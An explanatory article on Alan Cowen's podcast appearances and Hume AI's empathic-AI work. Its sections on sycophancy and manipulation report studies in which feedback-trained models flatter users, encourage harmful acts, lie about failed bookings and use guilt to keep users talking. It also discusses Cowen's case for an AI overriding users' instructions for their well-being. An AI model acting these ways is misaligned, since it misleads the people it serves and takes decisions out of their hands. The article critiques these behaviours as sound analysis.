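# Alan Cowen's interviews and podcast appearances on empathic AI

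## Who is Alan Cowen, and where has he spoken about empathic AI?

Alan Cowen is an emotion scientist who founded Hume AI in 2021 and moved to Google DeepMind in January 2026. Hume AI's software analyses how people look and sound and can hold a spoken conversation with them. "Empathic AI" is his name for AI that takes account of people's emotional expressions and acts as though their feelings matter. He has argued for it on podcasts and in the technology press since 2022, and he mainly demands that developers optimise such systems for people's well-being rather than for engagement (how much or how long people use a product).

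### From Berkeley to Hume AI

Cowen earned his doctorate in psychology at the University of California, Berkeley. In his papers there, he argued that people's expressions are far more varied than the standard datasets allowed for, and technology companies began writing to ask him which algorithms were best. He told Chad Pytel in thoughtbot's *Hume AI with Alan Cowen* (2022) that he answered that all of them had problems and most dealt only with the face. He worked with some start-ups, Facebook and Google. Minter Dial says in *Minter Dialogue with Dr Alan Cowen* that Cowen spent five years at Google. While there, he helped set up the company's research in affective computing, the study of software that detects and responds to emotion, and helped assemble GoEmotions, a dataset for recognising emotion in written language.

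His best-known study from that period appeared in *Nature* and covered six million videos from around the world, according to thoughtbot's *Alan Cowen*, a short guest biography. The team trained an algorithm to label 16 facial expressions, ran it over what were mostly home videos, and found that the same expressions largely turned up in the same kinds of situation in different countries. Cowen told Pytel that the algorithm captured only about half of the information that people take from an expression, because the team had to throw away many biased predictions.

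The bias came from the training data. Developers usually collect pictures from the internet and pay people to say what each face expresses, and those people also react to the clothes, age, sex and ethnicity of the person in front of them. They tend to see someone in sunglasses as proud, so an algorithm that learns from them labels everyone in sunglasses as proud. Cowen's remedy was to borrow the method of the controlled experiment. Participants see a random selection of images, videos or music chosen to provoke many different emotions, or carry out random tasks, and report on their own feelings and expressions. Since chance decides who reacts to what, a model cannot learn that women usually feel one thing and men another. (The method does nothing about a different worry, which is whether people react to a video clip in a study as they would to a quarrel at home.)

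Hume AI began by gathering this data. In April 2022 the company was a year old, had raised $5 million and was spending much of it on experiments. In December 2023, Cowen spoke of hundreds of thousands of participants when Nathan Labenz interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution's *Hume CEO Alan Cowen on Creating Emotionally Aware AI*. He spoke of millions in October 2024 on Infinite Curiosity Pod's *Voice-to-Voice Foundation Models*. By then, the company had raised another $50 million.

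### Semantic space theory

A dispute about what emotions are underlies the data collection. Cowen explains it in Every's *He Built an AI Model That Can Decode Your Emotions* (2024), an interview with Dan Shipper, who runs the online publication. The interview contrasts Cowen's theory with two others.

Paul Ekman, the psychologist who showed photographs of posed faces to people in Papua New Guinea, held that all humans share six basic emotions: happiness, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise. He thought each was part of our biology and had its own facial expression. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks the brain constructs emotions as it goes along. According to Every's summary, the brain starts with valence (how pleasant something is) and arousal (how much energy it carries), then uses context and past experience to turn them into a specific emotion.

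Cowen makes the same complaint about both. He told Shipper that emotion scientists have said "Let's posit what emotions are and then study them in a confirmatory way". Researchers using semantic space theory leave the number and kind of emotions open and try to derive them from data. They study how many dimensions emotional behaviour has, how states are distributed along those dimensions, and which words describe them most reliably.

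The first of these is a statistical question. When thousands of people judge thousands of expressions, some of the variation in their answers is noise, and some recurs across groups of judges. The number of dimensions is the smallest number of independent scales that can reproduce the recurring variation. Cowen pointed out to Prateek Joshi, the host of Infinite Curiosity Pod, that six separate categories with no blends would need only one variable, running from one to six. Representing blends takes more variables. He thinks the older theories lasted because the datasets were small, and with a hundred samples, two dimensions or six categories will often account for 90 per cent of the variation whether or not the theory is correct.

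With larger samples, he reports more than 20 dimensions in the voice and more than 30 in the face. The boundaries between them are gradual, and people see a face halfway between anger and disgust as half one and half the other. Convenience also partly determines the choice of labels, since ratings of contempt and amusement together can replace "schadenfreude", a word many participants do not know.

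The strongest evidence against reducing expressions to valence and arousal is a finding Cowen described to Labenz. His team had some people choose emotion words for an expression and others rate it on sliders, such as pleasant to unpleasant, calm to aroused or familiar to novel. The team could predict almost all of the explainable variation in the slider ratings from the words, but only about 20 per cent of the variation in the words from the sliders. If an expression conveyed little beyond pleasantness and energy, the sliders should have predicted the words much better.

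Cowen told Labenz that about 80 per cent of the variation in judgements is shared across countries, after allowing for disagreement between individuals, and that people agree across cultures more about "anger" than about "unpleasant". There is less agreement about "awe". People everywhere recognise the face that Americans call awe, but label it somewhat differently. To show Shipper how language can mislead, he said that if Americans tended to say "shock" where the British said "fear" or "surprise", nobody would conclude that the two nations had different emotions.

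These findings are less clearly a problem for Barrett's theory than the interviews suggest. Her theory says that people build many kinds of emotion, not just two, out of simpler material, which is compatible with a count of 30 dimensions. The agreement across cultures is harder to reconcile with her theory. Most of the findings also concern what observers see in an expression rather than what the person making it feels, and Hume AI has not always distinguished the two. Cowen told Pytel that Ekman's six emotions capture about 30 per cent of what people *perceive* in an expression. On its website, Hume AI gives the same figure as a share of the emotions people *experience*, which is a much bigger claim.

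### Expression measurement, prosody and EVI

Hume AI's early products measured expression by scoring a face or voice, moment by moment, on many dimensions, each with a label such as "amusement" or "contempt". Cowen told Labenz that a label stands for what people would take the expression to mean in isolation, and that it may be the wrong word in context. To interpret the scores for its own purposes, a client supplies examples, perhaps 100 or 200 customer-service calls that a manager has marked as good or bad, and the software learns which expressions go with which mark. Anger in a call centre may be a little contempt mixed with a little disappointment, much quieter than anger on a sports field.

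This definition partly answers a standard objection. When Hume AI was first announced, VentureBeat's *New startup shows how emotion detecting AI is intrinsically problematic* quoted a scientific review, with Barrett as lead author, to dispute the idea that anyone can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. A score that records only what onlookers would say doesn't depend on such inferences. "We never believed in mind reading," Cowen said in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 843 transcript* (2025). But he also told Labenz that Hume's models could help predict whether a speaker was feeling depressed, which is a claim about the person's state and needs its own evidence.

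Much of Hume AI's work concerns prosody, the tune, rhythm and timbre of speech as distinct from the words. Every spoken word has prosody. The company treats laughs, sighs and screams separately, as "vocal bursts", and finds more dimensions in them than in prosody. Cowen says this is because speech uses part of the voice's range to form words, while a sigh can use all of it.

In spring 2024 Hume AI launched the Empathic Voice Interface, or EVI, which applied its measurement of expression to conversation. Voice assistants had traditionally used one model to transcribe the user's speech, another to write a reply, and a third to read the reply aloud. Transcription lost the user's tone of voice. In December 2023 Cowen described one way to restore it, by inserting measurements of expression between the words as extra tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and training the model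 on both. By October 2024 he was describing a single model that takes in voice and produces voice.

He also gave Joshi an engineering reason for the merger. Even a transcription model needs to understand some language, if only to know that "Snoop Dogg" ends in two Gs, so three separate models each learn much of the same thing. The merged model learns to predict the next piece of speech much as a language model predicts the next word. Cowen said on TWiT that this alone makes it whisper back to someone who whispers. Post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model which responses to prefer, then steers it towards replies that evoke positive reactions. Cowen told Shipper that he saw EVI, which other companies can build into their own products, as an interface between a person and the tools a developer has built. He said its core task was to work out "What bits can I flip to make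 you happier?"

### The Hume Initiative

Cowen conceived the Hume Initiative, a non-profit, at the same time as Hume AI, which was its only funder in 2022. The initiative's purpose is to write ethical guidelines for empathic AI. Cowen told Pytel he wanted them to be concrete, because broad principles leave the decision about a particular product to someone, such as a judge, who may know nothing about AI or emotion.

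The Hume Initiative's *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* begin with six principles all the same:

- Beneficence: the benefits of a use should substantially outweigh its costs.
- Emotional primacy: AI should not treat people's emotions as a means to an end.
- Scientific legitimacy: rigorous and inclusive science should support each application.
- Inclusivity: people from diverse backgrounds should share the benefits.
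- Transparency: the people affected should have enough information to make decisions about how a system is used.
- Consent: developers need the informed consent of those people, and The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* add that it must be ongoing.

The guidelines then sort uses into two groups. The Initiative supports some uses if they follow the principles and developers address the risks; Cowen's examples include health, digital assistants, photography and animation. It says it will never support others, and Cowen usually gives mass surveillance as the example. AOL's *Are you 80% angry and 2% sad?*, a press article from June 2024, noted that the list of unsupported uses is much shorter. Hume AI's terms bind its customers to the guidelines, and its *Use case guidelines* require every commercial application to follow them.

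On TWiT, Cowen called the committee that wrote the guidelines independent, which is generous given its ties to him and Hume AI. The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* lists eleven members, with Cowen first. The others include academics, a privacy lawyer and a former research director at Affectiva, another emotion-AI company. Two members, the Berkeley psychologist Dacher Keltner and Danielle Krettek-Cobb, the founder of Google's Empathy Lab, spoke regularly on Hume AI's podcast.

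### The appearances

That podcast, *The Feelings Lab*, ran from September 2021 to April 2023, with Cowen on the panel. Most first-season episodes covered a single emotion, such as horror, which the comedian Fred Armisen came on to discuss. Later seasons turned to technology. The podcast also included the only conference event in the table below, a panel tied to a workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

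Most of the release dates come from ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of alan cowen*, an automatic index. Its total of 61 episodes is too high because it lists one *Intelligent Machines* episode six times and includes programmes that only discussed him. In 2022, he introduced listeners to a new field on NVIDIA's *A Devotion to Emotion* and other shows. His busiest period came with the launch of EVI, when five interviews appeared in under five weeks. The first was a demonstration on This Week in Startups' *Empathic AI and its role in understanding human emotions* (2024), followed by Turpentine's *Emotion is all you need* and interviews on Generative Now, Every and Big Technology Podcast. Later that summer, Double Tap repeated an interview about companionship and manipulation, *Hume AI Aims To Give Artificial Intelligence More Empathy*.

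| Date | Programme and host | Main subject | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2022 | thoughtbot, *Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots*; Chad Pytel | Training data, the Hume Initiative | Full transcript |
| 15 April 2022 | *The Feelings Lab*, ICML workshop panel | Laughs, sighs and other vocal bursts | Show notes |
| 26 May 2022 | NVIDIA AI Podcast 170; Noah Kravitz | Computing and emotion | Show notes |
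| 4 March 2023 | *Minter Dialogue*; Dial | Artificial empathy, Hume's business | Show notes |
| 9 December 2023 | The Cognitive Revolution; Nathan Labenz | Datasets, measurement, alignment | Full transcript |
| 29 March 2024 | This Week in Startups 1922; Jason Calacanis | EVI demonstration | Chapter list |
| 8 April 2024 | *Emergent Behavior* (Turpentine); Ate-A-Pi | Emotion research, Hume's models | Chapter list |
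| 18 April 2024 | Generative Now; Michael Mignano | EVI's release to developers | Show notes |
| 24 April 2024 | *How Do You Use ChatGPT?* (Every); Dan Shipper | Semantic space theory | Long summary with quotations; transcript for subscribers |
| 1 May 2024 | Big Technology Podcast; Alex Kantrowitz | Reading emotion, applications | Show notes |
| 17 August 2024 (repeat) | Double Tap; Steven Scott | Risks and benefits of human-like AI | Show notes |
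| 12 September 2024 | *The Disagreement*; debate with Roman Yampolskiy | Existential risk from AI | Show notes |
| 30 October 2024 | Infinite Curiosity Pod; Prateek Joshi | Voice models, emotion theory | Full transcript, apparently machine-made |
| 29 October 2025 (recorded) | TWiT, *Intelligent Machines* 843; Leo Laporte, Jeff Jarvis and Paris Martineau | Manipulation, companions, regulation | Full transcript, AI-generated |

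The four full transcripts are the best evidence of what Cowen thinks, but they contain errors. In The Cognitive Revolution's transcript, he appears to give "Shopify" as an example of a blended emotion, where he must have said "schadenfreude". The TWiT transcript misspells his name.

Cowen was promoting a product in nearly all of these conversations, and most of the hosts cover start-ups or invest in them. Mignano, for example, is a partner at the venture-capital firm Lightspeed. The hosts tend to ask how the technology works and who will buy it. Sustained challenges are rare and come mainly from Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who holds that advanced AI cannot be controlled, and from the three journalists on *Intelligent Machines*.

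## Why does Cowen say AI should be optimised for well-being?

Cowen expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI, and he thinks a system that decides for people has to know what is good for them. But instructions leave out much of what people care about, as he explained to Pytel on thoughtbot in 2022. He imagined a household robot whose hungry owner asks for the most delicious healthy meal it can make from whatever is in the kitchen. The cat is in the kitchen and is lean meat, so the robot cooks it.

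The robot has followed its instructions exactly. Its owner didn't mention the cat because nobody lists all the things they don't want cooked. But a robot that had observed the owner with the cat every day could have learned that the cat made the owner happy, and that cooking it would be a disaster. This is a small case of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI pursue what people actually want. Cowen's answer is that emotional reactions contain the information that the instruction left out. He told Shipper in Every's interview that what people prefer is simply what will bring them more happiness, awe or amusement. (People also care about things they will never react to, such as what happens to their children after they die, and it is hard to see where those fit.)

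He went further on The Cognitive Revolution in December 2023, arguing that an AI must rank well-being above everything else, including the user's request: "It needs to actually override the objective that you give it." If a user asked an AI to make their bank account as full as possible by next week, it could sell their car or take out a ruinous loan. Cowen wants the AI to predict how each option would affect the well-being of the user, other people and animals over the next week, month and year, and to rule out the harmful ones. It would have to predict well-being as accurately as it predicts the bank balance. The same ranking would make the AI refuse to help a user who wanted to hurt someone. Because it addresses both accidental and deliberate harm, Cowen called this approach "basically the solution to the alignment problem".

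That claim is too strong, because Cowen has described a goal, and developers still have to make sure that a trained system has that goal rather than one that only looked the same during training. He also didn't say how an AI should weigh one person's well-being against another's. Labenz was almost out of time and didn't press him on either point.

Labenz asked whether AI's capabilities were growing faster than people's ability to control them. Cowen said he was "very much worried" about this and called alignment "extremely urgent". He took some comfort from the fact that AI companies had stopped publishing their best ideas, which he thought had slowed them all down. He also admitted that nobody can be sure an AI improves people's lives without following those people for years. He proposes instead to train a model on existing recordings of human interaction, from which it can learn "emotional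 affordances", the opportunities a situation offers to change how someone feels. The model would start out better at this than any human and keep learning after its release. He then said that data on well-being exists just as much as data on bank accounts. That is hard to reconcile with his admission, because a bank balance is an exact number that somebody already records.

### How the training would work

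Cowen told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that happiness is the experience of positive emotions in the moment, while well-being also includes satisfaction with life, which depends on how people look back on those experiences. In his view, well-being needs a mixture of emotions, including love, excitement and surprise, which an endless supply of cute cat videos can't provide. On TWiT in 2025, he said he would measure whether people express happiness, report it, show objective signs of it, and are healthier.

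The first stage of training is measurement, which relies on Hume AI's randomised studies. In some of them, participants talk to each other and report what they think the other person felt. Developers can train a model to work out what a participant was reacting to, without relying on an onlooker's opinion of their face. The model should then give the same expression the same score whether the face is old or young.

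Next, Hume AI trains existing language models on tens of billions more tokens of conversation, with these scores inserted among the words. The models learn how an expression affects what someone says next, and how a sentence affects the listener's next expression. The second matters more for Cowen's purpose, because it lets a model estimate how the listener will react to a reply before giving it.

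The last stage is post-training, which usually relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Cowen told Labenz that developers would learn the "bitter lesson" that RLHF doesn't scale. The phrase comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods using more computing power eventually beat hand-crafted ones. Cowen's objection seems to be that someone has to judge each answer, whereas people react to what they hear all the time. He would use those reactions as the reward, over minutes or hours, or over days when the same person keeps using a product. The model would learn to give answers that leave people satisfied and advice that improves their lives.

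Scale is the weaker part of this argument. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that companies can also collect thumbs-up ratings from users at no cost. A delayed reaction adds information about consequences, but it isn't clear how much of this information Hume AI was using. In 2024 Cowen told Every that EVI was "already optimized for people to be satisfied coming out of the conversation", which measures its effect on them only over minutes.

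By 2025 Cowen had a substitute for the long-term data. He said on TWiT that, with permission and in controlled settings, Hume AI has other people listen to a conversation and say whether it was good for the user. He said people are "pretty good at that" and usually react badly when they hear someone falling in love with a bot. The method depends on how often the listeners' verdicts match what later happens to the user, and he gave no figures for that.

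### Sycophancy and shallow signals

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users instead of helping them. When Laporte suggested that it comes from optimising AI for people's feelings, Cowen disagreed and called it "a byproduct of optimizing for signals that are too shallow".

An invented example shows what he means. A user plans to leave a salaried job to open a café and asks an AI about the business plan. A flattering reply praises the plan. A candid reply points out that rent would swallow half the takings and suggests trying a weekend stall first. Suppose we score the user's reaction out of ten, straight away and again after a month:

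| Reply (invented scores) | Immediate reaction | After a month |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 8 | 3 |
| Candid | 5 | 7 |

A model trained on the first column learns to flatter, while one trained on the second learns to be candid. If developers combine the two and give the immediate score a weight of *w*, the flattering reply scores 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 5*w*, and the candid reply scores 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*), or 7 − 2*w*. The flattering reply scores higher whenever *w* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Adding a long-term measure is therefore not enough if the immediate one has too much weight, which can easily happen because immediate reactions arrive with every sentence.

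In practice the second column is also hard to fill in. The user hears only one of the replies, and in the following month may quarrel with a landlord, sleep badly and talk to the AI thirty more times. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for training on long-term well-being, call this a credit-assignment problem, because it is hard to tell which of the many earlier replies helped or harmed the user. They suggest three solutions, from cheapest to most expensive. Developers could score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as giving emotional support without automatically agreeing. They could train a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out. Or they could wait, collect the outcomes and compare whole conversations. Cowen's plan resembles the second option, but someone has to collect real outcomes before the predictions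 can be trusted.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report an experiment close to the café example. They trained one shopping assistant on ratings from the end of each conversation and another on ratings that took account of a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. Language models played the shoppers and raters during training. Then 200 people used one assistant or the other to choose products whose features they couldn't see. They rated the assistant, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirements, and rated it again. The first assistant's average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5, while the second's went from 3.69 to 3.71. The regret rates were 64 and 23 per cent respectively. This is good evidence for Cowen's diagnosis, although the outcome was unusually easy to judge, since shoppers learned within minutes whether, for example,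 a television had 8K resolution.

OpenAI ran into the same problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The company said in its first statement, reproduced in the community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", much the same diagnosis that Cowen gave six months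 later.

Waiting longer before measuring may not be enough, however. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. People with the sycophantic AI felt better after their conversations and more understood than people with the neutral one. By the end they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. But the three AIs did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being. A developer who rewarded good moods after each conversation would have trained the model to flatter, and one who measured mood after three weeks would have noticed nothing wrong. Cowen is right to want many measures,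 and the choice of measures may matter as much as the delay.

People don't notice some of the harms they suffer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude in *Who's in Charge?*, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Some people who had sent messages that Claude drafted regretted it at once ("it wasn't me"), but most of those who had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed went on believing them. If a researcher had asked these believers a month later whether the AI had helped, many would presumably have said yes. Cowen's outside listeners might detect this kind of harm better than any follow-up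 with the user.

### Can expressions show what people feel?

All this assumes that Cowen's main instrument works. In a 2019 review that VentureBeat used against Hume AI, Barrett and her colleagues wrote that anger can be read from a scowl only if angry people scowl most of the time and people who scowl are usually angry. They concluded that the evidence supports neither assumption well enough for anyone to infer an emotion from a face with confidence.

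Cowen's 2021 *Nature* study of home videos is evidence that expressions aren't random or purely local, but it didn't test whether they show what people feel, because the people in the videos never told the researchers how they felt. Cowen's remark about mind reading on TWiT was a reply to Laporte, who had suggested that Cowen spent his early career showing that emotion recognition doesn't really work. Cowen added that he had always thought expressions "rich and informative". He and Barrett can both be right about that. In its own studies, Hume AI asks people what they feel, which gives the company a way to check its models. A signal that is often wrong about a single moment can still be useful on average.

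Averages can also mislead. Cowen told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that people in Britain and East Asia are less inclined than Americans to smile broadly, and that exaggerated positivity isn't always sincere. A model that rewarded visible delight would underrate British people's happiness unless someone corrected for this difference. Effort can also look like distress. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an athlete in severe discomfort at the gym who is proud of a personal record.

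An imperfect measure is a bigger worry when it becomes a target. A researcher who uses smiles to estimate happiness will make some mistakes, many of which may cancel out, but a model rewarded for smiles will learn to do whatever produces them, including things that don't make people happy. The review's findings are therefore more damaging to Cowen's training method than to his measurement products.

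### Does training on reactions teach manipulation?

Williams and colleagues tested this with simulated users. In one setting, users tempted by drugs, theft or violence confided in a chatbot therapist and gave it positive feedback if it encouraged them, and the model learned to do so. When the researchers made only 2 per cent of users respond this way, the model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

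The users were simulated, and the researchers deliberately gave some of them bad judgement. The experiment still resembles Cowen's proposal in the respect that matters, because the person the model can influence also supplies its reward. A voice model that picks up signs of distress may find vulnerable users more easily than a text model can. Longer training horizons could also make manipulation worse, and Cowen's remedy for flattery would give a model days to influence someone. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding behaviour over up to ten steps and found the training too unstable to show much extra harm, but they expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve.

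Outside judges help somewhat with this, because a model usually knows nothing about a third party who will rate the conversation later and so can't tailor its behaviour to that person's weaknesses. But when Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the results were mixed. A booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Cowen's human listeners might have noticed the problem, or they might have thought the assistant was being helpful by asking whether the trip was a good idea.

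### Who decides what is good for the user?

In the example of the cat, overriding the instruction gives the owner what they wanted. Overriding is harder to defend when people know what would make them happier and choose something else, such as an exhausting vocation or the care of a difficult parent. On TWiT Cowen said there is "no other moral good besides people feeling happy", or having other positive emotions. He credited this view to David Hume, after whom he named the company. Hume wrote that reason is and ought only to be the slave of the passions, but his passions include desires of every kind. In the same section of the *Treatise* he says it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater, so he is an odd authority for an AI that overrules such a preference.

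Sharma and colleagues object to the idea more directly. They argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI which substitutes its judgement for the user's risks disempowering the user, even when it is meant to help. Anderson and colleagues share Cowen's goal but drop the override. They want companies to offer at least one mode optimised for long-term well-being, which users can switch on. The AI would act as a coach if the user wanted one, give its reasons when it disagreed, and let the user have the last word. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people.

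Leaving the choice to users also has a drawback. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, and asked which one they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6 per cent) chose the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. Many of the users who most need a candid AI may therefore never switch it on. Cowen's override would reach them, but only by letting the company that trains the model decide when people are wrong about their own lives.

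## How does Cowen separate empathy from manipulation?

An AI that has learned what makes people feel better has also learned how to influence them. Paris Martineau raised this with Cowen on *Intelligent Machines* in October 2025, asking where the line was between empathy and manipulation. She pointed out that the Hume Initiative's guidelines prohibit manipulation, but said that working out someone's emotional state and shaping replies to satisfy them is "kind of by definition emotional manipulation", however noble the intention.

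According to TWiT's transcript, Cowen said that manipulation and personalisation differ only in "what the end goal is". He argued that nobody calls it manipulation when another person wants to make them happy, and he sees no reason to call it that when an AI acts for someone's long-term well-being.

### Is a good goal enough?

People do accuse others of manipulating them, though, even when the aim was to make them happier. Suppose a woman thinks her brother would be happier single, and falsely tells him that his girlfriend has been mocking him. When he finds out, he will feel manipulated, even if his sister was right that he would be happier.

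Philosophers mostly define manipulation by the means used to influence someone. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle sorts their definitions into three main groups. The first treats manipulation as bypassing a person's reasoning, for example by influencing them in ways they don't notice. The second treats it as trickery that leaves people with a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, and the third as pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. Noggle adds that few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

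Cowen has some support. Anne Barnhill, whom Noggle quotes, defines manipulation as typically not in the target's interest, although her definition also requires a fault in the belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator produces. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, since people use it all the time to soothe each other's insecurities. Cowen could have accepted Martineau's description and said this kind of manipulation is harmless, but then he would have had to say which methods are harmless, which his answer lets him avoid.

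Reacting to a tone of voice needn't involve a bad method. A tutor who hears that a pupil is frustrated and slows down is giving the same explanation in a form the pupil can use. The difficulty comes from training on people's reactions. Michael Klenk, another philosopher whom Noggle discusses, thinks manipulators influence people without regard to whether their method reveals good reasons. A model rewarded for how people feel afterwards fits that description fairly well, because a true remark and a comforting falsehood get the same reward if they leave the listener equally content. Measuring contentment a year later helps only if the falsehood has done damage by then.

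Cowen had a stricter test in 2022. On thoughtbot he described an algorithm that detects that someone is in a bad mood, perhaps because a late food order fell through. It then shows them something provocative and draws them into a comment thread to keep them in the app. He objected to using people's moods to get them "to do something we otherwise wouldn't want to do", and said people should know how algorithms use signs of their emotions. These conditions concern what the user wants and knows, so they rule out some well-meant influence too. They would have been a better answer to Martineau. They also allow most of the override that Cowen proposed in 2023, because an AI can openly refuse to sell someone's car. The refusal becomes manipulative if the AI leads the owner to believe that they changed their own mind.

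### Engagement and goodbyes

Most of Cowen's warnings about misuse concern AI that is optimised for engagement. He told Pytel that engagement is often a reasonable proxy for what people want, but that we don't always know how an AI increases it. In April 2024 he told Every that AI characters optimised for engagement can manipulate users into feeling inappropriate sympathy for them.

Companion apps already do something like this. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye 200 times on each of six apps, after short exchanges, with lines such as "I think I'll log off now". Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies used guilt, a tempting hint or some other tactic to delay the departure. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, never used these tactics. Cowen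 would have predicted that, but Flourish is only one app, and the researchers studied the replies, not how each company trained its characters.

The team then tested whether the tactics work. A chatbot called Jessie talked to 1,161 people for 15 minutes each. Each person had to say goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could then leave immediately or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

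| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages per person | Extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the plain farewell did. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger led people to write more in response to all five tactics, but enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. A developer who counted messages would have recorded these longer conversations as a success, which is good evidence for Cowen's distinction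 between engagement and well-being.

The appeal to sympathy that he had warned about was the least effective tactic, but these people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. It may work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

### Who makes sure the goal is a good one?

On *Intelligent Machines*, Jeff Jarvis objected that Cowen's good intentions don't bind anyone else, so once Hume AI has demonstrated what the technology can do, nothing stops other people from using it for bad ends. Cowen didn't get to reply, because Martineau followed with a broader question. If emotions drive everything, she said, whoever controls the emotional inputs can control a person. Cowen answered that humans have their own well-being to look after and an AI doesn't have to, so in theory people should be able to trust a properly built AI more than a human. His answer leaves out the AI's owners,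 who have interests of their own and whose power Martineau was asking about.

Later Jarvis asked about propaganda that stirs up people's emotions. Cowen said that Hume AI doesn't focus on where facts come from, and that an earlier layer of safeguards should remove propaganda. Hume AI assumes the facts are right and concentrates on whether a conversation is good for the person. This leaves a gap, since a propagandist can make people furious with carefully chosen true facts.

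Hume AI's main protection against misuse is the contract that binds its customers to the Hume Initiative's guidelines. Cowen told Pytel that some customers would need to adjust their products first, and that those with an unsupported use couldn't use the platform. He thought this would also help the business, because a company that wasn't going to do anything unethical anyway might as well commit itself publicly and attract customers that way.

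The contract gives Hume AI grounds to cut off a customer, and concrete guidelines make a breach easier to establish. But Hume AI has to discover the breach and then act against a company that pays it. In 2022 it was licensing training data as well as models, and it would presumably see very little of what customers did with models they had trained on their own machines. Cowen didn't explain on thoughtbot or TWiT how Hume AI looks for breaches. The contract also doesn't bind rivals who copy the technology without becoming customers, which was Jarvis's point.

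Cowen also told Shipper that the long-term interests of the business and of humanity coincide. De Freitas and colleagues found some support for this in their final experiment, where manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, though popular companion apps still use them.

### Empathic concern without feelings

Cowen told the *Intelligent Machines* hosts that "empathy" can mean three things. Cognitive empathy is the ability to predict what someone feels, and a psychopath can have it. Emotional empathy means sharing the feeling, as when people cringe at the sight of someone in pain. Empathic concern is caring about the other person's feelings. Cowen wants AI to behave with this kind of empathy, although he says AI feels nothing.

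This distinction is more useful than the one he offered Martineau. Measuring expressions gives an AI cognitive empathy, which is as useful to a swindler as to a nurse. Whether the AI also shows concern depends on what its developers reward. If one company trained a voice model for engagement and another trained the same model for well-being, both systems would be good at detecting when someone was lonely.

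When Laporte asked whether AI should have emotions of its own, Cowen said definitely not, because people would then have to take its emotions into account. He also argued that if a language model did have feelings, its words would not be a reliable sign of them. Human emotions evolved to promote survival and reproduction, whereas a language model learns to predict the next word and then to prefer replies that are good for the user. Anything it found pleasant or unpleasant would relate to those tasks, so an AI that sounds sad is probably not sad. If it has feelings, Cowen said, they should match the user's, so that it is never happier when the user is sadder.

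That is a good reason to distrust how an AI sounds, but it doesn't show that the AI feels nothing, which Cowen also asserted. If he is right about both, a companion that sounds hurt when the user leaves is inviting sympathy for a feeling it doesn't have. Those who define manipulation as trickery would call this manipulative even if the companion were trying to keep a distressed person talking until help arrived. (It might still be the right thing to do.)

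### Companions and loneliness

Cowen thinks many people already benefit from asking an AI for personal advice, although he wasn't sure that a great chatbot for this existed yet. He said on TWiT that some people prefer an AI to a human because it doesn't judge them, and that many of the questions they take to psychologists are basic ones, such as how to respond to a friend, what somebody meant or how to make friends.

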